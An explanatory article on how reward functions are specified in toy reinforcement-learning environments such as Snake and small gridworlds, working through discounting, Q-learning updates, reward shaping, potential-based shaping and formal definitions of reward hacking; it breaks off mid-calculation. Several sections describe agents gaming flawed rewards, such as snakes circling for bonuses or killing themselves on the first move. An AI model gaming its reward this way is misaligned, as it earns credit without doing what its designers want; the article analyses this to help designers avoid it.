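# Hard-coded and learned rewards in simple reinforcement-learning environments, and why designers misjudge what an agent will do for them

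## How the reward in a toy environment is specified

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings (the environment) change in response, and a rule called the reward function produces a number, the reward. Over thousands or millions of rounds, the agent more often chooses the actions that brought higher rewards. Nobody shows it the correct action, unlike in supervised learning, where a program learns from examples that people have labelled. Designers have to express what they want from the agent in the reward function.

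Designers often get a reward function wrong, even though writing one looks easy. The agent then collects plenty of reward while doing something its designer never intended. Toy environments are useful for studying how this happens because they are small games and grid puzzles that run on a laptop, and a person can follow every move. In the smallest ones, it is even possible to calculate the best behaviour exactly.

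### Snake, step by step

In a game of Snake on a 10 × 10 grid, the snake moves one cell per time step. When its head reaches the food, the snake grows by one cell and new food appears in a random empty cell. When its head hits a wall or its own body, the snake dies. A programmer might give the agent +10 for eating, −10 for dying and 0 for any other step. *Influence of Different Reward Functions*, a student project by Dwenger, Hawkins and colleagues that trained Snake agents under five different rewards, used these numbers as its baseline.

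The state is the situation at one time step, which in Snake means the positions of the head, the body segments and the food. Programmers often give the agent less information than that. In the Snake game of *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2023), the agent gets a short list of yes-or-no entries for the direction of the food, the obstacles next to the head and the way the snake is facing. An action is a direction the head can move. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and training changes this rule.

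An episode is one game, from the starting position to the event that ends it, called termination. A game of Snake terminates when the snake dies or fills the board. Because the snake could otherwise circle forever, programmers usually add a step limit, such as 1,000 steps in Hugging Face's *Snake Environment* or 4,000 in InstaDeep's *Snake Environment*.

The agent's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards discounted. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the weight of a reward once for every step of delay:

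G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a snake that eats on its 3rd and 8th steps and dies on its 12th earns a return of 10 × 0.99² + 10 × 0.99⁷ − 10 × 0.99¹¹, or about 10.17. The undiscounted sum is 10; the return is slightly higher because the death comes last and is discounted most. Discounting also favours speed, even though the code has no explicit reward for it. Food on the 100th step adds only 3.70 to the return, and at γ = 0.98 it would add 1.35. The discount factor is therefore as much a part of the task specification as the +10 for food, though beginners tend to treat it as a technical setting.

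### From a line of code to a change in behaviour

The whole reward function of this example fits into a few lines:

```
function reward(event):
    if event is "hit wall" or event is "hit own body":
        return -10
    if event is "ate food":
        return +10
    return 0
```

Q-learning, a standard algorithm that university courses like to teach with Snake, turns these numbers into behaviour. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state s and action a: the return it can expect if it takes that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. Most of the time it picks the action with the highest estimate, and now and then it picks one at random, so that it also tries moves it currently rates as poor. After each step it corrects the estimate:

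Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α is the fraction of the error that one correction removes.

Say α is 0.1, the food lies one cell to the right, and the snake's estimate for moving right is 2.0. It moves right, eats, and receives 10. In the new state its best estimate is 4.0, so the bracket is 10 + 0.99 × 4.0 − 2.0 = 11.96, and the estimate for moving right rises from 2.0 to 3.196. The next time the snake steps into the cell next to the food, from a state where its estimate for that move was 0, the estimate rises by 0.1 × (0 + 0.99 × 3.196 − 0), or about 0.32, although the step itself earns no reward. Over many games the value of food spreads backwards, one step at a time, along the routes that lead to it. A fatal step has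 no next state, so the bracket is −10 minus the old estimate.

A table of Q-values works for very small boards. Larger boards have too many states to list, so a neural network, called a deep Q-network (DQN), estimates the values instead.

The reward enters the update as the single number r. A Q-learning agent has no access to the if-statements that produced it, or to the comments, or to the programmer's reasons. WalkingLabs' *reward design* makes the same point: what the algorithm gets is "only this scalar signal". (The general framework does not forbid an agent from knowing how its rewards come about. The agents in these projects simply don't.)

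A line of the reward function has no effect until some action triggers it. In *AlphaSnake*, Du, Gemp and colleagues (2022) gave their agent an extra +10 for filling a 10 × 10 board. They calculate that a player choosing moves at random would do this within the limit of 1,200 steps in fewer than 3 out of 10¹⁵ games. Such a bonus therefore has practically no effect on a Q-learning agent that starts out playing at random.

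Another consequence is that a programmer can misread his own reward. In *Reinforcement Learning in Python with Stable Baselines 3*, a tutorial on a popular library of ready-made algorithms, the printed Snake code sets a variable called `reward` to −10 when the snake dies. But the function that returns the reward to the agent uses another variable, `total_reward`, which the death penalty never changes. A snake that dies 100 pixels from the apple receives (250 − 100)/100 = +1.5 on the fatal step, the same as if it had lived. The snake still loses whatever reward it would have earned later, but the agent never receives the penalty that anyone reading the code would expect.

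### Four things that beginners merge

It helps to distinguish what the designer wants, the task metric for judging success, the reward function, and the behaviour that training produces. Du and colleagues describe all four unusually clearly. They want a snake that wins as often as possible and, as a lower priority, wins quickly. Their metrics are the number of wins in 1,000 games of at most 1,200 steps and the average score. Their reward is +1 for an apple, −10 for losing and +10 for winning, with γ = 0.98. They say they chose these values arbitrarily and found that they worked. The trained snake won 944 games.

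Even the metric does not exactly capture what the designer wants. The same paper tests a snake that follows a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route through every cell of the board. This snake can never hit itself and, given enough time, always fills the board, so somebody who cared only about safe play would call it perfect. But it won none of its 1,000 games, because the step limit cut it off at an average score of about 30.

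The gap between metric and reward is the one that courses most often overlook. The University of Illinois' *CS 440/ECE 448 Assignment 12* asks students for an agent that eats as many food pellets as possible without dying, and says this corresponds to maximising its reward. Whether it does depends on the reward values. In an earlier edition of the course, *CS440/ECE448 Spring 2019* (2019), the reward is +1 for food, −1 for death and −0.1 for every other step. If two snakes each eat ten pellets and then die, one after 70 steps and one after 200, they are equal by the metric of food eaten, but their total rewards are 3.1 and −9.9.

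An agent may also fail to behave as its reward favours. An optimal policy has the highest expected return under the reward as written, but training may not find one. Dwenger and colleagues lowered the reward for food to +1, kept the reward for death at −10, and trained five agents with identical settings. Two never learned to eat, and the other three levelled off at 25 to 27 points per game, so at least some of the agents did not learn an optimal policy. They also report that their snakes kept running into themselves, which they blame on the input, because it did not include the position of the snake's body. Changing the reward would not have supplied that information.

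An agent can disappoint its designer for several reasons. The reward is misspecified if the optimal policy under it is not what the designer wanted. Exploration has failed if training settled on a poor policy because the agent never came across a better one. In reward hacking, also called specification gaming, the agent earns high reward through behaviour the designer did not intend. A snake that goes round in circles could be an example of any of these, and watching it is not enough to tell which.

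### Hard-coded and learned rewards

The reward in the pseudocode above is hard-coded, meaning that a programmer wrote the rule by hand. A learned reward is a function fitted to data, such as people's judgments of which of two recorded games looks better, or demonstrations by a good player. A model, usually a neural network, takes in a state or a stretch of play and outputs the reward, so nobody writes a rule like "+10 for food".

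In most Snake projects, the agent learns a policy but the reward is fixed code, so an agent that "learned to play" did not learn what counts as playing well. Du and colleagues, for example, train a neural network that proposes moves and predicts how well the game will go, but the rewards of +1, −10 and +10 stay the same throughout. Retraining the network from scratch would produce different weights without changing the line of code that returns +10. Q-values can be mistaken for learned rewards because they are learned numbers attached to states and actions. They are predictions of the return, so they depend on a reward function that already exists.

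### Sparse rewards and the terms designers add

The most direct way to hard-code a reward is to use the task metric itself. InstaDeep's environment, which follows the one used in *One Step at a Time* (Bonnet, Caron and colleagues, 2021), gives a reward of +1 for each fruit eaten and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, an episode's rewards add up to the number of fruits eaten, which is at most 143 on a 12 × 12 board. Dying carries no separate penalty, but the agent misses the reward for any fruit it could still have eaten.

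Such a reward is hard to learn from because it is sparse, meaning that the agent receives it on few steps, whereas it would receive a dense reward on most. On an empty 10 × 10 board, two random cells are on average 6⅔ steps apart, so even a short snake that always takes the direct route gets no reward on about six steps out of seven. An untrained snake does far worse. In tests by Du and colleagues, random play averaged a score of about 6, against 98 for the trained agent. Other toy environments are even harder. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a robot on a 5 × 5 grid carries dirt to a bin, and only 4 of the 25 cells matter for the reward. That was too few for standard Q-learning to find any route to reward within a practical training budget.

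Reward shaping means adding rewards for progress so that the agent learns faster. The Stable Baselines tutorial shows why designers are tempted to use it. Its first agent learned to stay alive much longer than random play but ate almost no apples. The author reasoned that an agent can't learn that eating apples is rewarded if it never happens upon one. He therefore subtracted the distance to the apple from the reward, so that every step would give the agent some information.

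Distance terms are the most popular kind. The teaching site Making With Code pays its snake +1 for each step towards the apple and −1 for each step away, and *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* does the same on top of its payments for eating and dying. Dwenger and colleagues tried two versions. One pays a small bonus for turning in the direction that shortens the route. The other pays for position, so that a cell near the apple earns more than a distant cell on every step the snake spends there. The cleaning gridworld uses a more careful formula, γφ(s′) − φ(s), where φ is minus the distance to the current objective. With γ = 0.99, going from distance 5 to distance 4 earns 1.04, and going from 5 to 6 earns −0.94. (Terms of this form leave the optimal policy as it was, which the simpler distance terms do not guarantee.)

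Other additions to the reward depend on time. Hugging Face lets the user set a reward for each time step and suggests two options, a small bonus to encourage staying alive and a small penalty to encourage fast eating. The suggested bonus is 0.01 per step, which adds up to 10 over a full game of 1,000 steps, as much as the suggested reward for eating ten fruits. The environment reports the number of fruits eaten separately from the reward, so a user can notice when the two diverge. In *Playing Snake with RL*, a game that exceeds 100 steps per cell of the snake's length ends with the same −10 penalty as a collision.

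| Reward | Food | Death | Other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstaDeep | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dwenger and colleagues, baseline | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Dwenger and colleagues, direction bonus | +10 | −10 | +0.25 if the turn is right |
| Dwenger and colleagues, position bonus | +10 | −10 | (greatest distance − distance)/55 |
| *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* | +10 | −100 | +1 closer, −1 farther |
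| University of Illinois, 2019 | +1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Hugging Face, "encourage survival" | +1 | −10 | +0.01 |
| Hugging Face, "fast fruit collection" | +10 | −1 | −0.01 |

These reward schemes are all for the same game, but no two are the same. The penalty for dying ranges from zero to ten times the reward for one item of food.

### What to achieve, and how

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, advise against most of these additions. They say the designer should use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how. In their example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them and still lose the game, so it should be rewarded only for winning. They suggest putting any knowledge of how to play into the agent's starting policy or its first value estimates. In Snake, that would mean starting the Q-table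 with higher numbers for moves towards the food. Experience can then overwrite the hint where it is wrong, whereas a reward for moving towards the food remains throughout training.

The line between "what" and "how" is less sharp than the advice suggests. Sutton and Barto themselves describe a maze in which every step gives a reward of −1, which is legitimate because the designer wants a quick escape. Whether the same penalty in Snake is a "what" or a "how" depends on whether the designer cares about speed or only counts food. If the metric is food eaten per game, even the −10 for death in the baseline reward is an addition to the goal.

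The textbook also reports that in experiments from around 2010, agents with limited time, computation and information sometimes came closer to the designer's goal when they trained on a reward that differed from it. It is therefore reasonable for a designer whose snake never eats under a sparse reward to add another term. The weakness is in how he chooses that term, which Sutton and Barto describe as usually an informal trial-and-error search. He trains an agent, looks at what it does, adjusts the numbers and trains again.

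## What calculation shows about the behaviour a reward favours

Before training an agent, a designer can find out which of several behaviours a reward function favours by adding up the reward each would earn. For Snake, this can be done by hand with a few assumptions. The main candidates are a snake that goes for the food, one that stays alive by circling, and one that dies as soon as it can. Comparing a few candidates can prove that one of them isn't optimal, but it can't prove that the best of them is optimal. In a small, fully known environment, value iteration can show whether it is. This algorithm repeatedly recomputes the value of every state from the values of the states that can follow it, until the values stop changing.

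Unless stated otherwise, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and food earns +10. A reward of c on every step forever has a return of c/(1 − γ) = 100c. A per-step reward that looks tiny in the code can therefore outweigh the reward for food.

### The risk that food is worth

Suppose the food lies in a narrow gap, and the snake dies with probability p if it goes in. If it survives, it has earned 10 and is otherwise as well off as before. Call the size of the death penalty D and the return from staying out of danger V. Going in earns (1 − p)(10 + V) − pD on average and staying out earns V, so eating pays only if

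p < 10 / (10 + D + V)

(This ignores the discount on the few steps it takes to get in and out. If food earns something other than 10, that number replaces both tens.)

| Scheme | Food | Death | Other steps | V, circling for ever | Eating pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Heavy death penalty | +10 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 1/11 |
| Survival bonus | +10 | −10 | +0.1 | 10 | 1/3 |
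| Both | +10 | −100 | +0.1 | 10 | 1/12 |
| Hugging Face, "encourage survival" | +1 | −10 | +0.01 | 1 | 1/12 |
| Hugging Face, "fast fruit collection" | +10 | −1 | −0.01 | −1 | 1 |

A snake that circles for ever collects a discounted total of 10 from a bonus of 0.1, as much as it gets from eating once. The bonus makes the snake noticeably more timid when the death penalty is 10, but hardly matters when the penalty is 100, because a penalty that large already makes the snake timid. Under Hugging Face's scheme for fast eating, circling for ever is exactly as bad as dying, so any chance of food is worth taking.

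V is zero only if the snake can expect no further reward. If it can expect another 30 points of food, V = 30 and its limit is 1/4 even with no death penalty, because dying would lose it that food. For a designer who cares only about food, 1/4 is the right limit. A penalty of 10 lowers it to 1/5 and a penalty of 100 to 1/14, so either makes the snake more careful than the designer wants.

In his lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars. Everybody ranks arriving above staying parked, and staying parked above crashing. Knox asks what risk of a crash would make driving and staying parked equally good under the reward. In his example, arriving returns 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. This ranking is correct, but a drive with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward favours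 driving even though the people in the example would rather stay parked. A designer who checks only the ranking will miss this mismatch.

Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe an agent that has to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. The designer adds a reward for balancing, which acts as a survival bonus. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles and collect the balancing reward.

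### The cost of a step

A penalty on every step has the opposite effect. At −0.2 per step, circling for ever is worth −20 and dying at once is worth −10, so a snake that never finds food does better to die. This is true whenever the penalty is larger than D(1 − γ), which is 0.1 here. A snake that eats regularly does better to stay alive, because on a 10 × 10 board it can reach food about every 6⅔ steps and earn far more than it loses. An untrained snake is much closer to one that never finds food than to one that eats regularly.

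Under the University of Illinois reward, without discounting, eating one pellet offsets the penalty for ten steps. The snake that ate ten pellets in 200 steps ended with −9.9, while a snake that hits a wall on its first move ends with −1. The second snake scores much higher even though it eats nothing.

*Reinforcement Learning in Python with Stable Baselines 3* describes an accidental case of this kind of suicide. After the distance to the apple was subtracted from the reward, the agent settled on games of exactly one step with a reward of −10, in which the snake immediately turned back into its own body. The tutorial's explanation, that the agent had learned that "living is very painful", is about right, but the code shows where the penalty came from. At that stage the code, carried over from the preceding part of the tutorial, rewarded only the change in a running quantity that started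 at zero. On the first step, that quantity dropped from zero to minus the whole distance.

If the apple is 200 pixels to the right and the snake moves 10 pixels per step, its first step earns −190 and each of the next 18 earns +10. Its discounted return is about −26 by the time it is one move from the apple. Eating the apple earns +1 for growing, but a new apple appears elsewhere and the code penalises the snake for its distance from it. Dying on the first step is the better choice, because the code overwrites everything else with the death penalty and the snake gets only −10.

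Survival bonuses and step penalties each add the same constant to every step. This can change which policy is optimal, though it is easy to assume that it can't. As Knox points out, the optimal policies stay the same if all possible trajectories from a given state have the same length. In Snake the lengths vary because the snake can end the game by dying, so a survival bonus rewards staying in the game and a step penalty discourages it.

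### A bonus for getting closer

Suppose the snake gets +1 for each move that brings it closer to the food and nothing for a move away. A short snake can circle a 2 × 2 block of cells. Wherever the food lies outside the block, two of the four moves bring the head closer and two take it farther away, so the loop earns 0.5 per step, or about 50 over an endless game. That is five times the reward for food, so this reward scheme seems badly flawed.

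But the loop isn't optimal. A snake that heads straight for the food gets +1 on every step and +10 at the end. Over an average trip of 6⅔ steps, that totals 16⅔, or 2.5 per step, which is five times what the loop yields. A loop with positive reward therefore shows that a reward is flawed only if the loop yields more than the behaviour the designer wants.

Still, the loop changes what the snake should do when eating is dangerous. A long snake doesn't fit into four cells, but it also earns 0.5 per step on any closed route that avoids the food. With V = 50 and D = 10, eating is worthwhile only if the risk of dying is below 1/7, compared with 1/2 under the baseline reward. The bonus causes harm late in the game, when the board is crowded, so a designer who watches only the first minute of play won't see it.

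The same bonus fails from the start in a task where reaching the goal ends the episode. Knox uses a grid in which the agent should reach a goal cell quickly, and gives it +1 for each action towards the goal and 0 otherwise. From five cells away, the direct route earns 5. Stepping back and forth earns an average of 0.5 per step indefinitely, so an agent following the best policy never reaches the goal. In Snake, the food reappears as soon as the snake has eaten it, so the snake can earn the bonus again by moving towards the new food.

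Giving a reward of −1 for moving away removes most of the problem. Over an endless game, the 2 × 2 loop is then worth at most about 1 instead of 50. The remaining value comes only from discounting, because the gains in each round come before the losses.

### A distance reward, added up

After the snake repeatedly killed itself, *Reinforcement Learning in Python with Stable Baselines 3* changed the reward to 250 minus the distance in pixels. It anticipated that the snake might circle the apple instead of eating it, and suggested a bonus large enough to prevent that. The figure it gave, "Maybe 1,000 or 5,000", was a guess. The size needed depends on whether the code gives the full distance reward on every step or only the change in it since the last step. The finished code gives the full reward on every step.

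The board is 500 pixels wide, the snake moves 10 pixels at a time, and apples appear at random on a 49 × 49 grid. A short snake can circle through the eight cells around the apple, at an average distance of 12 pixels, and earn about 238 per step. If it eats the apple, it gets the bonus once, but the next apple is on average 255 pixels away in a straight line and 33 moves away along the grid. On the way, its average distance from the apple is about 128 pixels, so it earns roughly 116 less per step than it would by circling, or about 3,800 less over the 33 moves.

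This quick estimate is too low. A distant apple costs more per step and also takes more steps, so the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance, and the average loss is greater than the loss for an average apple. Averaging over all positions of the two apples gives about 4,900 without discounting. With γ = 0.99 it comes to about 4,200, because most of the loss lies in the future while the bonus comes at once. (The sum assumes that the snake keeps close to the straight line and never dies.)

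An apple reward of 1,000 would have produced a snake that circles the apple, while 5,000 would have been enough on average to prevent this. The reward needed depends on where the apple is. At the centre of the board, eating the apple and then circling the next one is worthwhile if the reward is above about 2,200. In a corner, the threshold is about 8,200 because the next apple is likely to be far away. The author finally guessed high and set the reward to 10,000, which is enough anywhere on the board.

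If the reward had been only the change in the quantity, the snake would have gained the 10,000 on the step when it ate and lost it on the next, because the quantity includes the bonus for only one step.

Dwenger and colleagues' position bonus has the same form, divided by 55, and on a 10 × 10 board it is harmless in this respect. If distances count cells, a snake that leaves one food item for the next loses about 0.4 in position bonus, but gains 10 for eating. The code looks as suspicious as the tutorial's, and the difference is clear only from the calculation. However, the position bonus does make a snake more cautious, because circling right next to the food is worth about 30, which lowers the acceptable risk from 1/2 to 1/5.

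### Shaping that cancels out

A designer can avoid these sums by choosing a shaping term whose total is the same for every policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which terms have this property. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to each state, for example minus the distance to the food. For a move from s to s′, he adds the term that the cleaning gridworld uses:

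F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over n steps, the discounted sum of these terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two cancel (a telescoping sum). In an endless game with γ below 1, the first term on the right shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The snake cannot influence where it starts, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

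In the 2 × 2 loop, for example, the snake's distance from the food might go from 5 to 4, 3, 4 and back to 5. The four moves earn 1.04, 1.03, −0.96 and −0.95. With discounting, one round is worth 0.197, and endless rounds are worth exactly 5, which is −Φ(s₀). A snake that goes for the food also collects 5 from shaping in the long run. When it eats and the new food appears seven cells away, that step's shaping term is 0.99 × (−7) + 1 = −5.93. If a designer removes this term because it looks like a punishment for eating, the shaping terms no longer cancel.

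*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper, illustrates the repair with a simplified bicycle task. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives +100. If each move in the right direction also gives +3, a move forwards earns +2 and a move back earns −1. The round trip earns +1, so without discounting the rider can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the shaping reward instead comes from potentials that rise by 3 from one position to the next, a move forwards still earns +2 but a move back earns −4. The round trip then earns −2, the same as with no shaping.

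The proof shows that if Q(s, a) is the optimal Q-value of action a in state s under the original reward, then its optimal Q-value under the shaped reward is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a given state, the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that the identity holds for any policy, not just the optimal one, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping term without this form makes a poor policy optimal in some environments. It may not do so in a given environment, as the progress bonus in Snake shows, but the designer has to check this by calculation for that environment.

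A shaping term that does not change the optimal policy can still speed up learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose initial Q-values have the potential added. Potential-based shaping is therefore one way to follow Sutton and Barto's advice to put hints into the initial value estimates.

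When a game stops after n steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) doesn't cancel. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out that this matters because the agent can influence the state in which the episode ends. For example, if Φ = 18 − distance, where 18 is the greatest distance on a 10 × 10 board, a snake next to food that it can't safely reach has a potential of 17. If it circles for ever, shaping contributes −17 to its return. If it runs into a wall on the next step and keeps a potential of 17, shaping contributes only 0.99 × 17 − 17 = −0.17. Dying therefore gains it almost 17, which is more than the death penalty of 10.

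The remedy is to set Φ to zero in every terminal state, so that dying also contributes −17. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the standard condition and warns that a designer who learns the potential from data must impose it explicitly, because training won't ensure it. Some researchers deliberately give up the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy. The method in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves the terminal potentials as they are to get a stronger effect on learning speed.

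### Discounting and time limits

The same reward code can favour opposite behaviour at different discount factors. A programmer who raises γ to make the agent more far-sighted also increases the total value of any reward or penalty given on every step. With −0.2 per step and −10 for dying, a snake that can't find food gets a total of −20 from circling forever at γ = 0.99, so it should die. At γ = 0.97, the total is only −6.7, so it should live. The two options are equal at γ = 0.98. Similarly, a survival bonus of 0.1 per step is worth a total of 1 at γ = 0.9, 10 at 0.99 and 100 at 0.999. The acceptable risk of death for one item of food (with D = 10) therefore falls from almost 1/2 to 1/3 and then to 1/12.

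A penalty for running out of time can shrink in the same way. In *Playing Snake with RL*, the time-out penalty of 10 comes after 300 steps for a snake of length 3, so at γ = 0.99 it is discounted to about 0.5 at the start of the game. It does little to deter circling until the last few dozen steps.

A time limit also makes the best action depend on how much time is left. Suppose the hungry snake, again with −0.2 per step and γ = 0.99, plays a game that ends without a penalty when time runs out. It should die at once if 69 or more steps are left, and wait for the end if there are fewer. The best action can therefore differ between two positions that look identical on the board, and an agent that isn't given the remaining time can't tell them apart. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) concludes that the remaining time is part of the state. In its experiments, an agent that received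 the remaining time learned to stay where it was when it could no longer reach a goal.

Often a programmer adds a time limit that isn't part of the task, only to restart the game now and then so that the agent gets varied experience. The same paper advises treating such a time-out differently from a real ending. Suppose a snake's estimate for a move is 5.0, the best estimate in the next state is also 5.0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the game times out on that move. If the code treats the time-out like a death without a penalty, it leaves out the next state's value, and the estimate falls to 4.5 although the snake did nothing wrong. If the code counts the next state's value as usual, the estimate becomes 4.995. The paper calls the second method partial-episode bootstrapping and reports that it can improve agents' performance considerably.

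### When two rewards can disagree

The two Illinois snakes, which the metric and the reward rank in opposite order, are an example of a general relation between two rewards. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it what they describe as the first formal definition. One reward function stands for what the designer really wants, and the other, the proxy, is what the agent trains on. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under the two. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

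J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from one policy to the other raises one return and lowers the other. If no two policies are related in this way, the pair of reward functions is unhackable, and an agent can increase its proxy return without ever reducing its true return.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each room. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot cleans each room either always or never. A set of rooms with a higher proxy reward must include more of the two rewarded rooms, and adding the kitchen to the other set can at most make the true rewards equal. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Rewarding all three rooms equally can also be hackable, depending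 on their true values. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, equal rewards are unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, they are hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (true value 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone (true value 3).

The main theorem shows that once the agent can also choose at random, with any probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proxy that ignores the kitchen, for example, was unhackable when the robot either cleaned a room or didn't, but it becomes hackable when the robot can clean a room with some probability. If the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.5, the proxy return is 0.5 and the true return is 1.5. If it instead cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, the proxy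 return rises to 0.6 while the true return falls to 0.6.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state. The weight is how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. Each policy can therefore be treated as a point, and each reward function as a direction in which the return increases. If two reward functions have different directions and the policies fill a region without gaps, some small change in policy always raises one return and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues show that this still holds among only the policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy return, and among only those that are almost deterministic. A finite list of policies has gaps, and they prove that in this case every reward has some unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to it.

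Potential-based shaping passes this strict test because it preserves the ranking of all policies. Almost nothing else a Snake programmer might add to the reward passes. The theorem is less useful as a warning than it sounds, because a test that nearly every reward fails can't separate dangerous rewards from harmless ones. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It also counts cases where an elaborate behaviour that an agent is unlikely to stumble on has high true reward and low proxy reward. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

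Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and propose another. They start from a reference policy whose behaviour is already acceptable, and consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their definition as follows: such a proxy is hackable if the policy that is best under it has a lower true return than the reference policy.

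The two definitions give different results for Snake's bonus for getting closer to the food. Circling for ever earns 50, more than eating once and then dying, even though only the second snake has eaten, so the reward is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. It is probably not hackable by the later definition, because the best policy under this reward keeps eating until the risk of dying reaches about 1/7 and would easily beat a reference snake that plays at random. The later definition is more relevant to deciding whether to use the bonus, though it requires knowing the best policy under the proxy.

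### Paying for the means

The distance bonuses all reward something useful on the way to the goal as if it were part of the goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) ask how small this error can be and still ruin the outcome. Their environment has three states. In the common state, where the reward is 0, the agent tries to move on and succeeds with a small probability ε. It then reaches the instrumental state, where the reward is −1 and it can either stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. Marklund and colleagues measure success by the average reward per step, without discounting.

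With M = 100 and ε = 1/100, a full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step, which no policy can beat. Suppose the designer changes the reward in the instrumental state from −1 to 5 because that state leads to the goal. The new reward is a twentieth of the reward for the goal. The full cycle now earns 105 in 102 steps, about 1.03 per step, but an agent that stays in the instrumental state earns 5 per step. Under the true reward, this agent gets −1 per step, the worst possible result.

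The general result concerns proxies that mix the true reward with the value of a state, meaning the reward the agent can expect later from there. The best policy under such a proxy gets −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough, however small the share of value in the mixture. A theorem about three states doesn't show that real tasks are this sensitive, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general version to future work. They attribute the problem to two features of the environment. The agent can't return often to the states with high reward, and it can return often to some state that has a low reward but leads to a high-reward state.

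This also explains why eating earned more than the loop in Snake. New food appears at once, so the snake can return to the high reward without waiting. Suppose instead that new food appears only 100 steps after the last meal, and that the bonus for getting closer applies only while there is food. A round of eating then earns 16⅔ in 106⅔ steps, or 0.16 per step, while the loop still earns 0.5. Circling is now better than eating, even though the designer hasn't changed the reward function.

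A designer can reasonably build the value of a state into a reward, depending on how they do it. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, because it leaves the agent almost nothing to learn. If the value of the instrumental state is used as a potential, the agent gains it on arriving and loses it on going back, whereas if it is used as an ordinary reward, the agent receives it on every step it stays.

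### From the best policy to the learned one

All these results concern the returns of policies, which are the same whether or not an agent ever finds those policies. In the game with the bonus for getting closer, eating earns five times as much as the loop, but a snake that found the loop first could still get stuck there. Somebody watching would probably blame the reward, which would be a mistake because the reward favours eating.

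Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about how training moves from one policy to the next, because researchers understand this process poorly and training often stops at a policy that isn't optimal. They write that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking". An agent may never discover the flaw, or it may behave well for a long time and then find it as training continues. The tutorial's snake found the flaw early. Within 84,000 training steps it was killing itself on the first move, as one would predict from the sum. But the author could not have worked out from the sum alone whether his agent would learn to do this, or how long it would take.

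## What experiments with a deliberately flawed reward show

Only an experiment can show whether an agent will learn the behaviour its reward favours. Researchers build a small environment with a deliberately flawed reward, where they know the right behaviour, and train agents in it. They can then compare the agents' behaviour with both what the designer would want and what the reward favours.

### The same wrong behaviour with two causes

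*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) presents a teaching tool in which students edit a Q-learning agent's rewards and watch how it behaves. The agent starts in the top-left corner of a 5 × 5 grid and should reach a goal in the bottom-right corner. Two cells are walls, and two are pits that end the episode. Reaching the goal earns +10, falling into a pit earns −10, and any other step earns −0.1. The discount factor γ is 0.95. The goal is eight steps from the start, and the nearest pit is four steps away.

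Suppose a student gives the pit a positive reward R. One of the shortest routes to the goal passes right next to a pit after three steps. From there the pit is one step away and the goal five. The first three steps are the same either way, so only the rest matters. Stepping into the pit earns R, while walking on earns four step penalties and then the goal:

10γ⁴ − 0.1(1 + γ + γ² + γ³) = 8.145 − 0.371 = 7.774

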